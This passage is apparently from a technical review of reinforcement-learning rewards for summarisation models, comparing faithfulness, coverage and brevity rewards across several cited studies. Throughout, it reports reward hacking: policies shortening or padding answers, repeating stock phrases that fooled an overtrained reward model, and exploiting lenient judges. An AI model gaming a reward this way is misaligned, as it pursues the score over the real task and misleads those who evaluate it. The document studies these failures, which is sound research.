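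Training on faithfulness alone also made the models worse at tasks outside the faithfulness benchmarks. In creative writing, it cut Qwen's win rate against a fixed competitor from 0.208 to 0.108, and DeepSeek's from 0.046 to 0.016. Both models also did worse on a test that scores answers against task-specific checklists. Only the reward that combined faithfulness with preference improved both models over their untrained versions on faithfulness and on both of these tests.

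### What the coverage figures measure

Wang and colleagues describe their main coverage figure as "gated by grounding", where "grounding" means faithfulness. Despite what the phrase suggests, an answer with an unsupported sentence does not necessarily get zero for coverage. If it did, average coverage could never exceed the share of fully supported answers, but Qwen trained on coverage alone scores 0.546 for coverage and 0.097 for faithfulness.

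The overall coverage figures are plain averages of the scores in the paper's appendix, which gives separate results for each benchmark and judge. One result has a coverage of 0.941 and a faithfulness of 0.005. The published coverage formula has only one gate, which is that optional points count after all the required ones.

The paper also claims that rewards with a multiplicative gate, which multiply coverage by faithfulness, did badly on new tasks, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes a run with such a reward. The experiments do support a warning about rewarding faithfulness alone.

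The appendix also shows that about 70% of Qwen's average drop in coverage under the faithfulness-only reward comes from one benchmark, which asks for biographies from memory. Qwen's coverage on that benchmark fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under all five rewards, including coverage only, so putting faithfulness first can't be the specific cause. On two other benchmarks, average coverage rose slightly.

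The remaining loss comes from FACTS Grounding, where the model answers requests about a supplied document. This is the closest of the four benchmarks to summarisation. Averaging the two judges gives:

| Reward | Qwen: faithfulness | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: faithfulness | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 7.4 |
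| Equal mix | 0.61 | 0.72 | 13.8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 16.5 |
| Coverage only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 28.4 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 32.2 |

On this benchmark, both models cut more than half of their claims, as the arithmetic predicts. A rough calculation suggests that this alone could account for about three-fifths of Qwen's increase in fully supported answers. If errors in separate sentences were independent, about 92% of the untrained Qwen's sentences would have been supported. At that accuracy, writing 4.6 sentences instead of 9.5 would raise the share of fully supported answers from 44% to about 67%.

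For DeepSeek, the equal mix was slightly better on faithfulness than the faithfulness-only reward and far better on coverage. For Qwen, the faithfulness-only reward greatly improved faithfulness but sharply reduced coverage.

### When the policy removes mostly errors

Other experiments with long answers found that a faithfulness reward can reduce false claims with almost no loss of true ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the answer and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, this training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

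The starting point helps explain the difference from FACTS Grounding. About 70% of the claims in the original biographies were incorrect, so the policy could shorten them a lot without removing anything true. The rule for biographies was also more lenient, since it did not penalize claims that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted. In Wang and colleagues' training, an answer failed if it contained an unsupported sentence, even one that no document contradicted.

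The result also depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened it, the policy again earned its reward with short, uninformative answers. The penalty isn't part of the rubric, but it can determine whether a faithfulness reward removes errors or information.

A policy can also stay faithful by choosing safer facts. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded only precision, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. This looks like the opposite of the shortcut they warn about, though their formula gave longer answers some advantage. It divided supported claims by total claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero, so with no unsupported claims, an answer with one supported claim scored 0.5 and an answer with fifty scored 0.98.

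The longer answers were less relevant, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. In one early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A summariser could similarly fill its summary with safe but marginal details, such as the year Mill Bridge opened, and the problem would not show in its faithfulness score or its length.

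Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, varied the weights more gradually. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions from memory, using three main rewards: recall of facts on a checklist, precision on the same checklist, and the estimated truth of all claims. On questions based on Wikipedia, the results included:

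| Weights (recall, checklist precision, truth) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.695 | 0.490 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 0.434 | 0.679 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 |

Raising the weight of truth to a half improved precision with hardly any loss of recall. Recall collapsed only when its own weight reached zero. When a reward checks only the claims a model makes, models adopt a strategy that Li, Wang and colleagues call "less-is-better". A recall weight of a quarter was enough to prevent this here, but they tested nothing between a quarter and zero, so a smaller weight might also have worked. The effect on recall also varied with the questions. On another benchmark, LongFact, the truth-only reward slightly increased recall.

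### Why put faithfulness first at all?

The usual argument for ranking faithfulness first is that readers can't recognise a fabrication without the source. Someone who reads that repairs to Mill Bridge will cost £3 million can't tell that the figure in the article is £2 million. Readers also expect a summary to leave things out, so they know to consult the source when they need more, but they may act on a false statement without checking because they don't expect one.

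But readers can't see an omission either. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a missing fact leaves no passage in the summary to check. Even readers who know that summaries are incomplete can't tell which fact is missing. If a clinical note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next doctor may assume the patient has none and prescribe penicillin, even if every statement in the note is true.

Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries from emergency departments, in which 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations, a much smaller gap. These counts don't show which faults did more harm. An invented diagnosis could easily matter more than several missing details, so the right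 priority depends partly on what the summary is for.

Omissions can be hard to find even with the source in hand. A reader can check a suspicious claim by searching for one passage, but must read the whole source to discover what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which physicians reviewing notes caught planted omissions at about the same rate as planted errors. Model judges were much worse at detecting omissions. The researchers tested eight judge designs on clinical notes and copies that contained one deliberate fault. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two notes apart when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

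Training can favour faithfulness over coverage even if the designer never intended to put faithfulness first. A judge that simply looks for faults penalises false additions fairly reliably but misses many omissions, so the policy can still earn more reward by saying less. Giving coverage more weight doesn't help much if the judge can't detect what is missing.

Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the conversation and then checking whether the note contained each one. Song and colleagues score coverage of news articles similarly. The list gives the judge something specific to look for, but it only partly solves the problem, since the more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two methods detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

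## What happens when coverage comes first?

If a reward gives credit for each fact a summary includes and hardly penalises anything else, an extra sentence may raise the reward and rarely lowers it by much. Suppose a rubric for the bridge article gives each of the ten key facts a weight of 0.09 and gives the remaining 0.1 only if the summary contains no unsupported claims. The policy has written eight claims, each with a 90% chance of being supported. There is already a 57% chance that at least one is unsupported, in which case the 0.1 is lost and further false claims don't reduce the reward. A ninth claim of the same accuracy therefore lowers the expected reward from this criterion by only about 0.004. Adding it raises the total expected reward if it has more than a 5% chance of supplying a missing key fact.

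A policy trained on this reward should write longer summaries, and these should contain more unsupported claims even if the policy's accuracy per claim doesn't change. At 90% accuracy, a summary with eight claims contains 0.8 unsupported ones on average, and a summary with 24 claims contains 2.4. Faithfulness, measured as the share of claims that are supported, is 0.9 in both. So an experiment that counts unsupported claims can find a decline in faithfulness when one that measures the share finds none.

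### Early results from human preferences

The OpenAI study of Reddit posts is the oldest relevant evidence, although its reward predicted people's overall preference rather than measuring coverage. Models with high coverage scores also tended to have high overall scores, which suggests that coverage still mattered a great deal.

The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained improved most on coverage, but they also improved on accuracy and every other axis. Labellers gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to 45% of the summaries by the larger of these models, which had 6.7 billion parameters. They gave a 7 to 20% of the summaries by a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, and to 23% of those written by the posts' own authors.

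Some of the improvement came from length, as the trained models wrote longer summaries, close to the limit of 48 tokens. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries people prefer from their sources and the ratio of their lengths. When they used it to compare summaries of equal length, people's preference for the larger trained model's summaries over human-written ones dropped by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the model that had only learned to imitate.

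Labellers also gave longer summaries of news articles higher scores. They gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the news site's highlights, which were a third shorter, an average of 5.54. After an adjustment for length, the score for the first three sentences fell to 5.68.

The reward model exaggerated this preference. The researchers had labellers improve summaries with small edits and asked other people to choose between the two versions. When the edit made a summary longer, both people and the larger reward model preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 66% of the time (the paper's main text gives 63%). A smaller reward model also tended to favour padding. On posts in which people told embarrassing stories without asking for advice,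 it preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end to the same summary without it about two times in three.

The researchers then tested the effect of optimizing such a reward too far by training several policies against an earlier reward model, with different penalties for drifting from the original model. People liked the summaries better after light training, but liked them less and less as training went further, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's judgements.

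Eight summaries from one of these overtrained policies all contain the words "negatively effecting", and six mention some kind of compromise, on subjects as different as a broken fridge and old scars. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing the fridge "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. But the policy had learned stock phrases that earned reward whatever the post was about, and some of these phrases probably describe things that never happened.

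### A rubric made mostly of content

Mahmoud and colleagues studied a reward much closer to pure coverage and allowed answers of up to 2,000 tokens. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions rather than to summarise. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection.

To see what these rubrics reward, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions (about 26 per question) by type. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by leaving something out or avoiding errors, made up 8.6%. The table shows how much of each type the model satisfied before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of two judges.

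| Type of criterion | Example | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | Names at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | Uses language a layperson can follow | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice | Recommends seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
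| Topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The researchers think this imbalance arises because it is easy to list what a good answer should contain, and much harder to foresee every way an answer could mislead, ramble or go wrong. The same is true of summaries. An editor can write down the ten key facts about Mill Bridge in a few minutes, but nobody can list all the false claims a summary might contain about it.

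After weighting, the presence-based criteria raised the score by about 13.4 percentage points, and the absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. The absence-based criteria had so little weight that the score would still have risen by more than 11 points if they had fallen by 20 points instead of two. The largest gain was on safety advice, perhaps because one standard sentence can satisfy that criterion for almost any medical question.

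The researchers then asked three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to compare the original model's answers with the trained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons produced a majority verdict on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the judges favored the trained model only when they used the rubric, and on eight they favored it only when they didn't.

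Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness, which is coverage under another name, improved. Safety fell slightly even though the trained model gave safety advice far more often.

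### More errors, or a higher rate of error?

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Satisfying absence-based criteria was unrelated to length. The researchers compared answers within each question because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all the questions hides the pattern.

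The share of claims that were false, however, had almost no correlation with presence-based criteria (−0.01). This is what we would expect if adding an uncertain claim risks little credit, because longer answers would then contain more errors at about the same rate.

The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect the length of the answers. The judges were told to score correctness by the number of errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and an answer with three or four gets a 3. An answer almost three times as long can therefore lose points even if it is just as accurate sentence by sentence. The judges were also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it makes the longer answers more likely to lose. The fall in conciseness is harder to discount, since it is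 more than three times as large and the trained answers were plainly much longer.

Another result helps to explain why the answers grew. With the rubric in its prompt, the original model earned 75% of the available credit in medicine, compared with 25% without it, when all three frontier models had to agree on the credit. A model trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, never got above 38% without seeing the rubric. The original model could evidently produce most of the required content when told what to include, so much of the difficulty lay in guessing what the rubric would require. Including more facts is an obvious way to guess right more often. A summariser doesn't see the list of key facts either, although the source limits what could be on it.

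The general pattern held in all four main training runs, which covered two subjects and two judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the drop to about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 points in science.

The researchers also tested the medical model trained with the stronger judge on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. These rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. The decline was milder:

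| | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in length | 177% | 67% |
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Verdicts with and without the rubric agree | 27.8% | 58.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the smaller effects fit HealthBench's better balance. But they trained the model on RubricHub's rubrics and used HealthBench's only for grading. The better balance could explain why the two kinds of verdict agreed more often, but it cannot explain why the answers themselves grew less and declined less, which must be due to the questions.

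### Credit for facts that are not there

A long list of content criteria also gives the judge many chances to award credit by mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this as the share of new credit that all three frontier models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the wrong share rose from 63% to 75% in science and, as mentioned earlier, from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it showed no upward trend in either subject. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini didn't help. The wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

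The figure is a share of new credit, so it can rise because false credit becomes more common or because real improvement slows. Both probably happened here. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end of training, while the frontier models' scores for the same answers levelled off.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples here apply them to the bridge article:

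- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. A summary mentions that repairs will take six months, and the judge marks "gives the length and cost of the repairs" as met.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge fills in something that the answer leaves out. A summary mentions the closure and the inspectors, and the judge marks "explains that inspectors found cracks" as met.
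- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but lacks the specific point. A summary mentions changes to public transport, and the judge marks "says that buses will run through Eastgate" as met.

All three types of wrong credit reward a policy for writing vaguely about a subject. A vague sentence takes less knowledge to write than a precise one and is less likely to be false, so a policy trained with a lenient judge could raise its coverage score while dropping specific facts from its summaries. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Clearer criteria might therefore help with any judge. For example, splitting "gives the length and cost of the repairs" into separate criteria for length and cost would remove the chance of partial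 credit.

The false credit hurt performance on HealthBench. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 in its first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less probable the policy made those answers when its prompt contained only the question. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores, so a designer could use it to decide when to stop training.

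### Did the imbalance cause the decline?

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the medical result "verbosity exploitation" and attributes it to the weight on presence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues more cautiously describe their evidence as correlational, because they never changed the balance of a rubric while keeping everything else the same. Rewarding content may well be the main cause, but the type of question, the length limit or the starting model could also have contributed.

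They also ran each configuration only once, so their error margins show how much the results vary between questions, not between training runs. Ryu and colleagues provide some reassurance on this point. They trained the same model on the same medical questions with a different judge, and also found that a coverage reward, before they tried to repair it, made answers longer, less precise and less preferred. But they reused the instructions for judging without a rubric, so their comparison also favours short, accurate answers. The coverage-only run by Wang and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because it differed from their other runs only in its reward. It produced many more claims and far fewer answers free of unsupported claims.

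The remaining doubt is that all the judges are models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the judges agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. But they tested this agreement only on individual criteria, such as whether an answer names three symptoms, whereas the 78.4% comes from judging which of two whole answers is better. Some doctors or patients might prefer the longer answers.

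### The closest test on summaries

Unlike a model answering from memory, a summariser can raise its coverage by copying more of the source. This makes the summary longer but not less faithful, so coverage-first training might harm conciseness more than faithfulness, at least while the model has room to copy more.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, come closest to testing this. They trained a model to keep a running summary while it reads a scientific paper in pieces or follows a conversation between a user and an assistant. After each new piece, the model rewrites its summary, and it can't look back at earlier text. Alongside a reward for success at the task, they used two further rewards, which in simplified form are

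$$\text{Sufficiency} = \log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)}, \qquad \text{Consistency} = \log\frac{q(z \mid H)}{q(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the new summary, $Y$ is the information the task will require, $H$ is the previous summary together with the new text, and $q$ is a probability estimated by a separate model. Sufficiency resembles coverage because it is high when the summary makes the required information easier to predict. Consistency resembles faithfulness because it is high when the summary is much more probable given the text than without it. The text does not make an invented claim more probable, so such a claim lowers the average.

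The researchers considered measuring consistency the other way round, by how well a reader can reconstruct the text from the summary. They rejected this because adding a false sentence to several true ones need not make the reconstruction any worse. Coverage scores can miss false sentences for the same reason. The researchers also argue that a policy rewarded only for sufficiency can succeed by making up plausible text that happens to match what the task requires.

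To test this, they trained one version with both rewards and another without consistency. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into claims and checked them against the source:

| | Papers: claims contradicted | Papers: supported claims per summary | Dialogues: claims contradicted | Dialogues: supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.50% | 33.0 | 11.04% | 18.7 |
| Without consistency | 0.56% | 49.9 | 6.48% | 22.0 |
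| With both rewards | 1.06% | 54.0 | 4.27% | 40.3 |

Leaving out the consistency reward had mixed results. For the dialogues, it raised the share of contradicted claims from 4.27% to 6.48%, as the researchers had predicted, but this was still well below the untrained model's 11.04%. For the papers, it did not raise the share of contradicted claims, but it made the summaries less useful. A model that answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone scored 51.5%, compared with 66.4% when training used both rewards. The difference in contradictions may arise because a paper states facts that the policy can restate, whereas a summary of a user's goals and mood has to rely partly on inference.

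On dialogue, the version with both rewards had a lower rate of contradicted claims but more of them per summary, roughly 1.9 against 1.6 without the consistency reward. This is because it wrote nearly twice as many supported claims, and that extra correct information was its main advantage.

Two features of the experiment probably limited the number of false claims. The summaries were strictly limited to 500 tokens for papers and 1,024 for dialogues, which prevented the growth that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The version without consistency was also never trained for coverage alone, because it still earned the task reward, which in the dialogues depended on describing the user accurately.

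Even so, the errors affected the assistant that relied on the summaries. In simulated conversations, Jeong and colleagues gave it only the latest exchange and the running summary. Summaries from the version trained without consistency lowered user satisfaction by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, compared with giving the assistant no summary. In conversations of ten or more turns, where the latest exchange left out more of what had been said, the same summaries raised satisfaction by 0.16 points.

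## What happens when brevity is rewarded?

Since a coverage reward tends to make summaries longer, designers often add a reward for brevity. That reward can measure how few words a summary uses, how little of it is redundant, or how well its length suits the reader. "Mill Bridge is closed and shut to vehicles" has only eight words but repeats itself. A summary that states each of the ten key facts about the bridge once has no redundancy, but it is too long for an alert on a commuter's phone and might be too short for a councillor who has to vote on the repairs.

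Many rewards measure length rather than conciseness as defined earlier, because a program can count tokens without a judge. But a policy can save five tokens by cutting a repetition, a key fact or a phrase such as "if all goes well", and the reward for shortness is the same in each case.

### The break-even rule

*SUMONE*, the summariser for the memory of AI agents, uses a linear length penalty. Its reward is

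$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $Q$, the sum of the two grades for reconstructing the history, runs from 0 to 2, $L$ is the summary's length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a sentence of $\ell$ tokens raises the reward only if the resulting gain in quality satisfies

$$\Delta Q > \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the maximum is 1,000 tokens, each token lowers the reward by 0.0005, so a 40-token sentence lowers it by 0.02. Dropping a sentence of that length raises the reward if the sentence adds less than 0.02 to the quality score.

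How much a fact adds to $Q$ depends on how the designer measures quality, while the penalty per token is fixed. If $Q$ were coverage of a list of ten key facts, each fact would add 0.1, or five times the penalty for the sentence. With a hundred key facts, each would add only 0.01, and the policy would drop any fact that took more than 20 tokens to state. *SUMONE* has a similar effect built in. It splits the history into blocks of about 512 tokens, hides half of them and averages the grades over the hidden blocks. A detail that helps to recover one block therefore counts for half as much in a 32,000-token history as in a 16,000-token one.

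GRPO adds to the pressure to write shorter summaries, because when two summaries of the same source are equally good, the shorter one gets the higher advantage, no matter how small $\lambda$ is.

The researchers tested four values of $\lambda$ on web-search tasks and on questions about long chat histories, and 0.1 worked best on both. At 0.01, the summaries were longer without a matching gain in performance, while at 0.2 and 0.5 the policy discarded useful information. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the search score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the chat score from 0.47 to 0.38. The search score may have fallen less because a search agent can look up a lost fact again, whereas the chat questions depend on what the summary kept.

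The best $\lambda$ for one rubric may not be the best for another. If the quality score ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the same $\lambda$ would penalise length twice as heavily relative to quality.

A length penalty also doesn't guarantee shorter summaries. This table compares *SUMONE* with the same two-billion-parameter model before training:

| Test | Text kept before | Text kept after | Score before | Score after |
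|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 8% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Programming | 23% | 31% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Chat histories | 6% | 11% | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The trained model kept more text on all three tests, so some of its improvement may come from the extra length. The penalty limited this growth but did not reverse it.

The researchers also trained a version with the same length penalty but a different quality score, in which a judge rated the summary directly instead of testing what another model could reconstruct from it. This version scored 0.36 on chat histories, worse than the untrained model. The reason may be that omitting a single fact hardly changes a judge's overall rating. If the quality score doesn't fall, the model gains reward by cutting even a useful fact.

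### Why qualifiers go first

A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits a claim, such as "about", "apparently" or "in adults under 40". Suppose the article about Mill Bridge says that engineers expect repairs to take about six months if they find no further damage, and the list of key facts says "Repairs will take six months." The policy can choose between two sentences:

| Sentence | Tokens | Covers the key fact? | Length cost |
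|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs will take six months. | 6 | Yes | 0.003 |
| Engineers expect repairs to take about six months if they find no further damage. | 15 | Yes | 0.0075 |

The second sentence is more accurate, but its penalty is 0.0045 larger and it earns no extra coverage. Key-fact lists often omit conditions because short single-fact sentences, like those in *FineSurE*, leave little room for them.

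Only the faithfulness score can offset the length penalty for keeping a qualifier. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.5 and the summary has eight claims, one unsupported claim lowers the score by 0.0625. Keeping the qualifier then raises the expected score if the judge would fail the unqualified sentence more than about 7% of the time. In a summary with fifty claims, an unsupported claim lowers the score by only 0.01, and the judge would have to catch the missing qualifier 45% of the time. So a modest length penalty needn't remove qualifiers, but it probably will if the judge overlooks missing ones or the summary is long.

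*Reward-Driven Summarizer*, a tutorial from Fireworks AI, which sells model training, uses the example of a news report about an "apparent explosion" that killed "at least three deputies" at a training site of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (LASD). The company first told an untrained model to stay within 50 tokens and put length ahead of coverage, but the model exceeded the limit. The company then trained it with a reward of 1 for any summary of up to 50 words and 0 for anything longer. After training, a sample summary read "An explosion at an LASD training site killed 3 deputies."

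The summary omits both qualifiers, although the report also says, further down, that three deputies were killed. A fifty-word summary would have earned the same reward, so the limit alone doesn't explain why this one has only ten words. But very short summaries are the safest way to stay within the limit, and this reward didn't encourage the policy to use the other forty words.

The company then added rewards for content while keeping the limit, and some of the uncertainty returned:

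| Reward for summaries within the limit | Uncertainty in the sample summary |
|---|---|
| Length only | None |
| Words shared with the article | "maybe accident", "unclear if more hurt" |
| Words shared with a list of key facts | "likely accidental" |
| Key facts and fluency | "apparent accident" |

The list of key facts includes two qualifiers, that the cause appears accidental and that further injuries are unconfirmed. The third summary keeps only the first. The fourth also says that the deputies died during explosives training, but the article says only that they were handling explosives at a training facility. These are single outputs from a demonstration, so they illustrate how the reward can affect qualifiers but don't show how often it does.

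### Lost qualifiers in ordinary summaries

Models often drop qualifiers even without a brevity reward. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- The original describes a specific group, but the summary describes a whole category.
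- The original reports a result in the past tense, but the summary puts it in the present.
- The original describes a finding, but the summary recommends an action.

One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The model left out the doses, the placebo and the duration, and added a safety claim that is not in the original conclusion.

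Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. The share was higher in the summaries, and for some models it rose further when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

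Across the models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high for three of the models as for expert human writers.

Prompting can therefore make the problem worse, but most models also broadened conclusions after a simple request, so it isn't the only cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers. They didn't test this, and the models they compared differ in much more than their training on ratings. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not describe current models.

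The researchers did not vary the length of the summaries, and brevity can't explain everything they found, because changing "was associated" to "is associated" doesn't save tokens the way dropping a dose or a duration does. Many of the broader conclusions contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A judge that only checks whether a summary sounds cautious would miss these conclusions, because a hedge doesn't specify which patients the trial included.

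*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) measures the effect of shortening itself on transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Summarising the transcripts removed conversational hedges and produced a smaller increase in formal ones. Shortening them by retrieval instead also made conversational hedges rarer, but did not significantly change how often formal ones appeared. Some of the lost hedges may have been mere hesitation, which a good summary can omit.

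If a policy already drops a qualifier in some of its summaries and keeps it in others, that variation lets GRPO reinforce the shorter version when brevity is rewarded. The two studies suggest that training would start from such a policy, but neither trained a model with a brevity reward, so neither shows that such a reward removes qualifiers.

### Fixed budgets and running summaries

Jeong and colleagues trained a model to update a summary while reading a paper in pieces. Instead of penalizing length, they let the summary use any number of tokens up to a fixed budget. They then had a separate model answer five multiple-choice questions per paper using only the final summary. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost a third of a point for a wrong one, and got 0 if it said that the summary contained too little information.

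| Budget in tokens | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Final length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 34.3% | 99 |
| 300 | 22.4% | 50.1% | 298 |
| 500 | 31.3% | 66.4% | 497 |
| 800 | 38.9% | 67.0% | 790 |

The trained model's summaries were more useful with a 100-token budget than the untrained model's were with 500 tokens. But it nearly filled every budget. Raising the budget from 500 to 800 tokens made its final summaries 59% longer and increased the score by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Under a linear penalty, most of that extra text would probably have fallen below the break-even point.

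Once a running summary is full, the policy has to delete something to add anything new. The untrained model mostly left its earlier text alone. It included about half of the claims from the first five pieces of a paper but only 15.4% of those from the 21st to the 25th. The trained model also included about half of the early claims, but it included 26.8% of the late ones. It did not do this by dropping early material. In a separate test with questions only about the third to seventh pieces, the trained model scored 48.6% and the untrained one 17.4%.

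At first, adding a token therefore displaces no other text, because the summary has room to spare. Later, it means losing the value of the least useful text that the policy could delete. A linear penalty instead deducts the same amount for every token, so it may discourage the policy from recording early details even while there is plenty of space.

A policy can also fit more facts into a budget by dropping grammar. Jeong and colleagues trained one version for sufficiency and consistency, their measures of useful and grounded information, with no reward for success at the task. Its summaries of papers contained more supported claims than those of the full version (63.4 against 54.0), but its score on the questions was only 50.3%. They explain that such training eventually drifts towards telegraphic text. Odd wording can earn a high consistency reward if the source makes it predictable. The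 researchers averaged this reward over the summary's tokens to avoid favouring long summaries, but averaging doesn't prevent clipped ones.

Fireworks AI's sample from training that rewarded words shared with the article has the same style: "Three LASD deputies dead explosion at SEB training place". Without the missing words, the reader has to guess that the explosion killed the deputies.

### Collapse without a brevity reward

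Summaries can shrink even when length isn't part of the reward, as some did when faithfulness was the only criterion. Song and colleagues trained models on news articles and US bills and saw summary length collapse when the only reward was UniEval's automatic scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They attribute the collapse to instability in GRPO. The scores may also have contributed, because none of them counts key facts, and a short summary has less room for errors or awkward sentences.

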